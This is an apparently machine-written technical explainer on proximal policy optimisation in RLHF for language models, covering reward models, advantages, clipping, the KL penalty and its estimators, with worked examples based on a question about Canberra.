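# Proximal policy optimisation in RLHF for language models, and how rewards given per segment affect its value estimates

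## Text generation as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its writing. People compare a few responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict which response they prefer, and training then shifts the language model towards text that this network scores highly. For the last step, researchers have mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

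A language model under RLHF usually receives a single reward after its last token (a word or piece of a word), whereas a simulated robot typically receives a reward at every time step. PPO then has to estimate how much each of several hundred tokens contributed to that single reward. Some researchers have tried to make this easier by scoring sentences, reasoning steps or conversation turns separately, which changes several of the quantities that PPO computes.

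### From comparisons to a reward

A language model could answer the prompt "What is the capital of Australia, and is it the country's largest city?" with "Canberra. Sydney is the largest." or "Canberra. It is the largest." The second answer is wrong and differs from the first by one word.

Supervised training shows the model human-written answers and raises the probability of each word in them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) object that this objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate every human example, including the poor ones.

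A person who reads two answers can easily say which is better, but giving each a mark is harder. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained marks on an absolute scale, and instead asked labellers to pick the best of four texts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank between four and nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

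The reward model learns from these comparisons. It starts as a copy of a language model, with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Training treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that a person prefers the first response, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns log odds into a probability. If the reward model gives the Sydney answer 1 and the wrong answer −1, the difference is 2 and the implied probability that a labeller prefers the Sydney answer is about 88%. Only differences matter to this loss, so one could add 100 to every score without changing it. Ouyang and colleagues fix the zero point by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations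 average 0.

Reward models predict human preferences only roughly. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the fifth group's preferences 69.6% of the time. Disagreement among labellers limits how high this accuracy can go, since those who produced the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

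A reward model can score any text, but it does not supply a text to imitate. The language model has to write something before there is anything to score. Reinforcement learning suits this situation because of a piece of algebra that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives in full. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the language model with parameters $\theta$, $a_t$ for the token at position $t$, $s_t$ for the text before it, and $R$ for the score of the finished response. Then

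$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The left side is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the average score. The right side involves only the score and the model's token probabilities, so the scorer doesn't need to be differentiable. It can be a reward model or a program that checks whether a sum is right. To estimate the direction, one can sample responses, multiply the gradient of each response's log-probability by its score, and average the results.

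### States, actions, returns and advantages

Reinforcement learning describes an agent that acts in a sequence of states and collects rewards. To apply this to text, we assume that each word and full stop in the example is one token (real tokenisers split text less neatly) and that the model ends each answer with an end marker. Each of the two answers then has eight tokens.

The *state* is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the *action* is the next token. The *policy* is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token given the state. Each action adds one token to the text to form the new state, so the environment adds no randomness. An *episode* is one response, from the first token to the end marker.

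The *reward* $r_t$ is the number that arrives with token $t$. In the standard setup it is zero for the first seven tokens, apart from a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the example leaves out. The eighth token carries the reward model's score. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given token to the end,

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less. Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations set $\gamma$ to 1. The score is a judgement of the complete response, and there is no good reason why a token should earn less of it for coming early. With $\gamma=1$ and a final score of −1, the return of the wrong answer is −1 from every one of its tokens. "Canberra" has the same return as the mistake.

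The *value* of a state is the expected return if the current policy continues from there: $V(s)=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t=s]$. Suppose the policy always begins with "Canberra." and then writes "Sydney" with probability 0.6 or "It" with probability 0.4, after which the rest of the sentence is certain. Before the third token, the value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Once the policy has written "It", the value is −1.

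The *advantage* of an action is the amount by which it beats the policy's average choice in the same state. Since the next state follows with certainty from the token, it comes to

$$A(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

"Sydney" has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and "It" has one of −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. Weighted by their probabilities, the two sum to zero, as the advantages in any state must. Every other token in the example has an advantage of zero because the policy had no real alternative to it. PPO multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by an estimate of the token's advantage instead of by the raw score. The advantage has to be estimated because nobody knows the true values for a real language model.

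### What counts as one action

An action can be a single token or a whole response. Ouyang and colleagues call their setup a "bandit environment", meaning that each episode has a single decision. The model receives a prompt, produces a whole response as one action, and gets a score. Stiennon and colleagues instead treat each token as a time step, with the reward at the end. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, since Ouyang and colleagues also train a value function and apply the drift penalty token by token. Lambert treats the choice as a matter of how the code assigns credit. The whole-response view computes one advantage and copies it to every token, while the token view gives each token its own.

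The segment lies between the two and might be a clause, a sentence, a reasoning step or a turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (the problem of working out which actions caused a reward), arranges the options in a hierarchy of episode, turn, segment and token. For tasks where the model browses the web or runs commands, Zhang treats a complete turn as the action. In these tasks, the environment does add something between turns, such as the contents of a web page.

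For the wrong answer in the example, with the true values known, the three views assign credit as follows.

| One action is | "Canberra." | "It" | "is the largest." and end marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole response | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| a sentence | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| a token | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |

The first row is unbiased, even though its treatment of "Canberra" looks unfair. Over many samples, "Canberra" receives +0.8 six times in ten and −1.2 four times in ten, which averages to zero. However, the coarse view adds noise, which takes more samples to cancel out, and this problem grows with response length. Zhang puts a typical RLHF response at about 500 tokens, hard competition mathematics at 10,000 to more than 30,000, and agent tasks routinely at 100,000 or more.

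The unit of action and the placement of rewards are separate choices. A method can score every sentence and still treat each token as an action, as much of the work on segment rewards does.

### Four networks and one round of training

A PPO run for RLHF uses four networks. The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The reward model, usually also frozen, scores finished responses. The value model, or critic, predicts the return from an unfinished response.

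The reward model and the value model are easy to confuse, especially as Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both start the value model from the reward model's parameters. The reward model estimates how much people would like a given text, while the value model estimates the score the current policy will end up with when it continues a given beginning. The value model's correct output changes whenever the policy does, so it has to keep training. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value model separate parameters from the policy's because updates to a shared network could damage the pretrained language model early in training.

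One round of training goes like this:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, sampling every token from its own distribution. The program stores the probability of each token at the time of sampling.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the score goes on the last token. Some responses hit the length limit before the end marker. Lambert recommends giving these a penalty instead of a score, since reward models rate cut-off text unpredictably.
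3. The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens. The gap between the two sets of probabilities becomes a small adjustment to the reward at each token, which on average penalises drift.
4. The value model predicts the return at every position in the response.
5. From the rewards and the predictions, the program computes an advantage for each token and a target for each of the value model's predictions. Both then stay fixed for the rest of the round.
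6. The policy takes several gradient steps on the batch, raising the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowering that of tokens with negative ones. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the probabilities stored in the first step. The value model takes steps towards its targets.
7. The program throws the batch away, and the updated policy writes the next one.

The sixth step is the reason for using PPO. A plain policy-gradient method takes one gradient step per batch and then needs fresh samples, but Schulman and colleagues wanted to reuse each batch several times without badly degrading the policy. In their summarisation runs, Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch of 512 responses. They trained on two million responses in total, or roughly 3,900 batches.

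### From robots to chatbots, and where PPO stands now

PPO took five years to go from first publication to use in chat models, mostly through work at OpenAI. Schulman and colleagues included no language tasks in their 2017 experiments. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the algorithm to GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, using a reward model trained on human choices and a penalty for drifting from the original model. With only 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its stylistic continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time, though its summaries mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and monitored their labellers more closely. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Ouyang and colleagues,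 including Schulman, extended the method from summaries to the range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. Labellers preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Much of the field has since dropped the value model, or critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source community has "largely abandoned critics" since DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt instead of predicting their returns. People cite memory use, simplicity and distrust of the value estimates as reasons. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes PPO with a learned critic as previously dominant and methods without one as recently preferred. *Unlocking the Critic*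 (2026) reports that training for reasoning models has converged on using a baseline computed from several samples.

*PS-PPO* (2026) proposes a method without a critic but describes standard RLHF pipelines as commonly using one. This need not contradict the other accounts, which mainly concern reasoning, where a program can check the answer, while *PS-PPO* describes training against a learned reward model. PPO is now also used for long agent tasks. *T1* (2026) uses it to train agents that operate a computer terminal, with a separate critic as large as the policy and the trajectory's reward placed on the final token.

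Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally performed better when each update used few responses, but GRPO matched or outperformed it as batches grew. The language-model runs used mathematics problems and terminal tasks, so they provide only indirect evidence about chat models trained on human preferences.

This account covers published research, much of it on open models. Frontier developers other than DeepSeek publish little about which algorithm they use. OpenAI described InstructGPT in detail, but Lambert writes only that ChatGPT, released later the same year, was "largely known" to use a variant of PPO. The shift away from value models is well documented in open research, but it is unclear whether it also holds at the companies with the largest training runs.

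## The clipped policy update

### The policy gradient for one token

PPO starts from the policy gradient, which is the average over a batch of tokens of

$$\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of the token at position $t$. A step in this direction changes each token's log-probability in proportion to its advantage.

In the Canberra example, the policy wrote "Sydney" with probability 0.6 and "It" with probability 0.4. The advantage was 0.8 for "Sydney" and −1.2 for "It". A language model computes these probabilities from scores called logits, one for each possible token. Over many samples, the average gradient with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability times its advantage, which is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for "Sydney" and 0.4 × (−1.2) = −0.48 for "It".

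This average is correct only for samples from the current policy. After one gradient step the policy has changed, but the batch was sampled from the old one.

### Reusing a batch

Suppose the first few steps raise the probability of "Sydney" from 0.6 to 0.7. The word still appears in only 60% of the stored responses. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the probability ratio

$$r_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

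where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. (The letter $r$ also stands for rewards elsewhere, but in this section it always means the ratio.) The ratio is 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17 for "Sydney" and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for "It". The average of $r_t\hat A_t$ over the old samples is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−1.2) = 0.2, which is exactly how much the expected score has improved, from 0.2 to 0.4. While the ratio is still 1, the gradient of $r_t\hat A_t$ equals the policy gradient.

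The match is exact because the example contains only one real choice. In a longer response, the ratio at a token corrects for the change in that token's probability but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. A policy that has learned to start its answers differently will reach states that the old batch rarely covers. The advantages are also noisy estimates from a limited number of responses. If a mediocre response happened to get a high score, repeated steps on $r_t\hat A_t$ can keep pushing the probabilities of its tokens towards 1.

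Schulman and colleagues compared the clipped objective with one that had no limit on the ratio, using seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clipped objective averaged 0.82, while the unlimited one averaged −0.39 because it did far worse than random on one task. An older algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), sets a hard constraint on the divergence between the old and new policies, which requires a second-order approximation. PPO builds the limit into the objective, so ordinary gradient steps are enough.

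### The clipped objective, case by case

PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(r_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the setting that did best in the robot experiments, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
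|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers the probability |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises the probability |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |

In the first row, a good token has already become 30% more likely. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so the token contributes no gradient. In the second row, a bad token has become 30% more likely. This can happen because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update that favours a word in one response may also favour it in another. The minimum is now the unclipped term, whose gradient still lowers the token's probability. Clipping would remove that gradient and leave the mistake uncorrected. *BAPO* (2025) writes the resulting gradient as two sums, one over tokens with positive advantages and ratios below $1+\epsilon$, and the other over tokens with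 negative advantages and ratios above $1-\epsilon$.

The objective in the second row has no lower bound, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 20 would have a very large effect on the update. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to a current training library, lists an extra threshold for such cases, set to 10 in its example configuration.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that clipping does not keep the ratio within the range. One large step can move a token's ratio past the boundary. The token's own gradient is then zero, so it does not pull the ratio back, and steps for other tokens can push it further out.

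With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the ratio can also misrepresent how much the distribution has changed. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0013 exceeds the upper limit, although the distribution barely changes, while lowering one from 0.99 to 0.80 stays within the range, although 19% of the probability moves to other tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a structural flaw and proposes limiting an approximation of the divergence between the two distributions instead.

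### Passes, normalisation, masking and averaging

In the robot experiments, PPO made ten passes over 2,048 time steps in minibatches of 64, or 320 gradient steps per batch. Language-model runs usually take far fewer. NVIDIA's example configuration uses four passes, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) used two gradient steps per batch. The ratio is always 1 at the first step, so clipping can only take effect from the second step on.

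More passes move every token's probability further from its value under the old policy. Clipping each token's ratio does not bound the change in the probability of a whole response, because the token ratios multiply. If each of 500 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, no token comes near the clipping limit, but the whole response becomes about 145 times as likely.

Before the gradient steps, most implementations normalise the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This makes the size of the update independent of the reward model's arbitrary scale. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, found that the original normalised each minibatch separately. Responses in that code's stylistic tasks all had 24 tokens, but when lengths vary and the mean is taken over tokens, long responses dominate it.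 For example, if a good response has 100 tokens with an advantage of +1 each, and a bad one has 900 tokens with −1 each, the mean is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6. Normalisation changes the advantages to +3 and about −0.33, so each token in the bad response is pushed down only a ninth as strongly as each token in the good one is pushed up.

Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the program pads the shorter ones to fill a rectangular array. A mask then removes everything after the end marker from the loss. The mask should keep the marker itself, since stopping is one of the policy's actions. Without a mask, the 100-token response above would add 800 positions of padding to the loss and the normalisation. A response that hits the length limit loses nothing to the mask, but it contains no end marker, so the policy gets no direct signal about stopping there. OpenAI's 2019 code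 avoided variable lengths by sampling past the end marker up to a fixed length, whereas its later summarisation code stopped at the marker.

The program must also average the loss, either over all tokens in the batch or first within each response and then across responses. The weights for the same two lengths are as follows.

| | 100-token response | 900-token response |
|---|---|---|
| One token, averaging over tokens | 1/1000 | 1/1000 |
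| Whole response, averaging over tokens | 10% | 90% |
| One token, averaging by response | 1/200 | 1/1800 |
| Whole response, averaging by response | 50% | 50% |

The standard form of GRPO averages by response, which spreads the same total weight over more tokens when a response is long. If two wrong responses have equal advantages and one is nine times as long, each of its tokens gets a ninth of the correction. Wrong answers should therefore grow longer during training. Correct ones should grow shorter, because short correct answers get a stronger push per token. Averaging over tokens, as NVIDIA's configuration does, removes this difference, but a few very long responses can then determine most of the update. These effects follow from the weights alone, and a reward model that scores long answers higher could easily outweigh them.

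### How often clipping acts, and whether it matters

Clipping rarely acts in RLHF. Hugging Face compared runs over the first two epochs of GPT-2 training and found that OpenAI's original code clipped about 0.5% of tokens. Replacing that code's version of the Adam optimiser with PyTorch's, which takes larger steps early in training, raised this to 2.0%. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.23 with the original optimiser and from 0.40 to 1.81 with PyTorch's, so clipping did not keep them within its limits in either case.

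Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, across models of about 7 billion parameters and two preference datasets. When they turned it off, along with the similar clip on the value model, the reward if anything improved slightly. They argue that PPO guards against large changes of policy, which are unlikely in a pretrained model because it already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. At each step, their starting model put about 60% of the probability on the most likely token and more than 90% on the top 16.

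This experiment gives good evidence that clipping is unnecessary when training barely reuses its data, but little evidence about training that makes four or more passes over responses of thousands of tokens. It took two gradient steps per batch, so only the second could be clipped, and the PPO-trained Llama model's responses averaged under 17 tokens.

Most later experiments train on mathematics without a value model, and in these the clip's upper and lower limits have different effects. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and removed one limit at a time. They measured the average share of problems solved over 32 attempts, and the share solved at least once in 32.

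| | Average over 32 attempts | At least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper limit did not change the average score but let the model solve a wider range of problems. Removing the lower limit seems to have hurt performance, but results varied too much across the three runs per setting to be sure.

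Clipping affects the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. A token with a probability above 0.83 cannot reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to exceed 1. When the policy strongly favours one token, the upper limit therefore restricts increases only for rarer tokens, which makes the policy more predictable. The lower limit mostly stops rare tokens from becoming rarer. Park and colleagues show that when the two limits are equally far from 1, the upper limit has the stronger effect and entropy falls, even when the rewards are random. NVIDIA's configuration sets the upper limit further from 1 (0.28) than the lower limit (0.2).

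There is less evidence for PPO with a value model. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) reports that entropy fell almost to zero under the standard clip on grade-school mathematics. A 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% with that clip, 58.7% with an asymmetric one and 61.1% with the paper's own clipping rule. The comparison includes no run without clipping.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, come closest to testing heavy reuse. They replace the clip with a quadratic penalty,

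$$r_t\hat A_t-\frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}(r_t-1)^2,$$

which is largest at the same boundary, $1+\epsilon$ or $1-\epsilon$ depending on the sign of the advantage, but pulls the ratio back when it goes past. On mathematics, clipped GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes per batch and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations. The penalty usually lasted longer, though it also broke down at 16 passes for two of the three model sizes trained from base models. So clipping is no guarantee of stability when reuse is heavy, and how one limits the ratio starts to matter.

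They also ran RLHF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a learned reward model but no critic. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 59.6% before training to 47.0% with clipping and 55.6% with the penalty. Responses grew longer during training with clipping, but their length stayed stable with the penalty. The penalty also slows policy changes within the clipping range, where clipping has no effect, and the clipped run used a library's default settings without tuning, so a smaller learning rate might have achieved some of the same benefit.

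### The previous policy and the reference model

Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each round, but not how far it moves from its starting point over many rounds. The ratio compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, and after each round the updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$. If a token started with a probability of 0.001 and its ratio reached 1.2 in every round, its probability would be about 0.095 after 25 rounds, even though the ratio never exceeded the clipping limit. An RLHF run can last thousands of rounds.

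The KL penalty, in contrast, measures drift from the reference model, which never changes. Schulman and colleagues used the same name for a different penalty, which measured divergence from the previous policy. They tested it as an alternative to clipping, and its best version scored 0.74 on the robot tasks, compared with 0.82 for clipping.

One can use either limit without the other. In its mathematics example, NVIDIA keeps clipping but sets the reference penalty to zero. When Çağatan and colleagues removed the reference penalty in their RLHF runs, IFEval accuracy fell from 47.0% to 44.1% with clipping and from 55.6% to 54.2% with the quadratic penalty. At these settings, the choice between clipping and the quadratic penalty affected IFEval accuracy more than the reference penalty did.

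## The penalty for drifting from the reference model

### The objective and its optimum

Reward models learn from comparisons between fairly ordinary responses, so their scores are least trustworthy on unusual text. RLHF therefore subtracts a cost for moving away from the reference model, and maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

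The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, taken over responses the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra reward needed to offset each unit of divergence.

Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

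The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Let $Z$ be its sum over all responses, and define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Then $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is negative unless $\pi=\pi^*$, when it is zero. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model with each response reweighted by $e^{R/\beta}$.

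Suppose the reference model gives the Sydney answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answer 0.4, and their rewards are 1 and −1. The Sydney answer's odds start at 1.5 to 1, and the optimal policy multiplies them by $e^{2/\beta}$, where 2 is the difference in reward. At $\beta=2$ the Sydney answer has 80% of the probability, and at $\beta=1$ it has 92%. At $\beta=0.1$ its odds are about 700 million to 1.

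Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, but doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. Hugging Face found that OpenAI's 2019 code rescaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference model.

### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior over responses, $e^{R/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and the optimum is the posterior. To make the likelihood a proper probability, the paper assumes that rewards are never positive, which one can arrange by subtracting a constant. Training then amounts to variational inference, a search for the network closest to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026)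 gives a short proof with $\beta$ written out and notes that the result was already known in research on control.

This reading explains why the penalty is useful even when the reward is flawless. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that better exploration or a more accurate reward would not prevent it.

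Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem, since reward maximisation degenerates without a penalty, while other methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. The equivalence is exact, so the dispute is mostly about which description is more useful. They concede that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why the average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training.

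### A small reward on every token

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio at position $t$:

$$\ell_t=\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

PPO gives every token a reward of $-\beta\ell_t$, and the last token also receives the reward model's score:

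$$r_t=-\beta\,\ell_t\quad(t<T),\qquad r_T=R-\beta\,\ell_T.$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the log-ratio is log 2 ≈ 0.693. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for that token is 0.069.

A sampled token can also receive a bonus. Suppose there is only one other possible token, with a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.75 under the reference model. Its log-ratio is −0.405, so it receives a bonus of 0.041. The average penalty over the two tokens is 0.014, which is $\beta$ times the divergence of 0.144 at that position. The penalty on any one token is a noisy estimate of this average.

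Some code removes the bonuses by setting negative estimates to zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports that AlpacaFarm, an open RLHF codebase, does this, and that it reduces the noise but biases the estimate. In the example, it raises the average penalty from 0.014 to 0.035. The penalty is also wrong if the program computes the probabilities at a different temperature from the one used to sample the text. In an informal test, Hugging Face found that the divergence rose faster than expected and performance fell when the temperatures did not match.

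With the penalty included, even ordinary RLHF has a reward on every token, and only the judgement of quality arrives at the end. The value model therefore has to predict

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R-\beta\sum_{u\ge t}\ell_u\ \Big|\ s_t\Big],$$

the expected score minus the expected cost of the tokens still to come. If a 500-token response drifts by an average of 0.02 per token, the total expected cost at $\beta=0.1$ is 1.0 at the start and 0.5 halfway through. To get this right the value model also needs some idea of how much longer the response will be.

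In the Canberra example, suppose the policy chooses "Sydney" with probability 0.6 and "It" with probability 0.4, while the reference model gives each 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty lowers the reward for "Sydney" by 0.018 and raises the reward for "It" by 0.022. The value before the choice falls from 0.2 to 0.198, and the advantages move slightly towards zero, from 0.8 and −1.2 to 0.784 and −1.176. As the policy drifts further, these adjustments grow until, at the optimum, they exactly cancel the difference in score and both advantages are zero.

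A penalty with a fixed $\beta$ restrains the policy less when the segment rewards add up to a larger total.

### The penalty as a reward and as a loss

PPO computes the penalty once per batch, subtracts it from the reward and then treats it as a fixed number. GRPO instead adds a penalty term directly to the loss and differentiates through it. The two methods generally give different gradients, even though they look interchangeable.

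The policy affects the average penalty in two ways, since it changes the penalty on a given response and also changes which responses come up. For any estimate $k$ of the divergence, the full gradient has a part for each:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

A penalty in the loss supplies only the first part, and a penalty in the reward supplies only the second. Whether the missing part matters depends on the estimator. Three are in common use, often under the names k1, k2 and k3. For a sampled response with log-ratio $\ell$, they are

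$$k_1=\ell,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell.$$

In the two-token example, the values for the two tokens are 0.693 and −0.405 under k1, 0.240 and 0.082 under k2, and 0.193 and 0.095 under k3. The averages are 0.144, 0.161 and 0.144. The k1 and k3 averages match the true divergence, while the k2 average is slightly too high. GRPO uses k3 because it varies less than k1 and is never negative.

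Judging the KL estimators by their gradients gives a different ranking. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) and *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both show this for samples drawn from the current policy.

| Estimator | Average equals the divergence | Gradient when placed in the reward | Gradient when placed in the loss |
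|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | yes | correct | zero on average |
| k2 | no | wrong | correct |
| k3 | yes | wrong | that of the divergence with its two arguments swapped |

Differentiating k1 gives $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which does not depend on the reference model and averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1. Using k1 as a loss therefore adds noise but no penalty. Differentiating k2 gives $\ell\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, the same term k1 contributes when it is part of the reward. This is an unbiased estimate of the divergence's gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence itself.

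Differentiating k3 gives $(1-e^{-\ell})\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which is close to the correct gradient only when the two models roughly agree. The following table compares the factors multiplying $\nabla\log\pi(y)$. A positive factor lowers the probability of $y$.

| Probability under the policy | Under the reference model | Correct factor | Factor with k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
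| 0.9 | 0.009 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −9.00 |

If the policy gives an output a much higher probability than the reference model does, k3 pulls it back too weakly, because its factor never exceeds 1. If the policy's probability for an output has fallen far below the reference model's, k3 produces a rare but very large correction.

The swapped divergence also has a different optimum. Tang and Munos give it as $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(c-R(y))$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the Canberra question, with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\beta=0.1$, the wrong answer has a probability of 1.9% at this optimum, compared with roughly one in 700 million under the intended penalty.

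Using k3 in the reward can give the penalty the wrong sign. For example, a token might have probability 0.01 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, k1 gives it a bonus of 0.23, which helps raise its probability back towards the reference, while k3 gives it a penalty of 0.67, which lowers its probability further and makes the next penalty larger. Using k2 in the reward causes the same problem, with a penalty of 0.27.

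### Later tokens, repeated passes and normalisation

A penalty in the loss has a further problem when it is applied separately to each token, because it ignores how the choice of one token affects the policy's drift at later ones. Tang and Munos show that such losses give at best part of the gradient for the whole response, even with k2. The missing part is each token's gradient multiplied by the sum of the log-ratios that follow it. When the penalty is in the reward instead, PPO includes that sum because each token's return contains the later penalties. In practice, PPO uses the value model to predict some of these penalties, so errors in the value model affect the penalty as well as the score.

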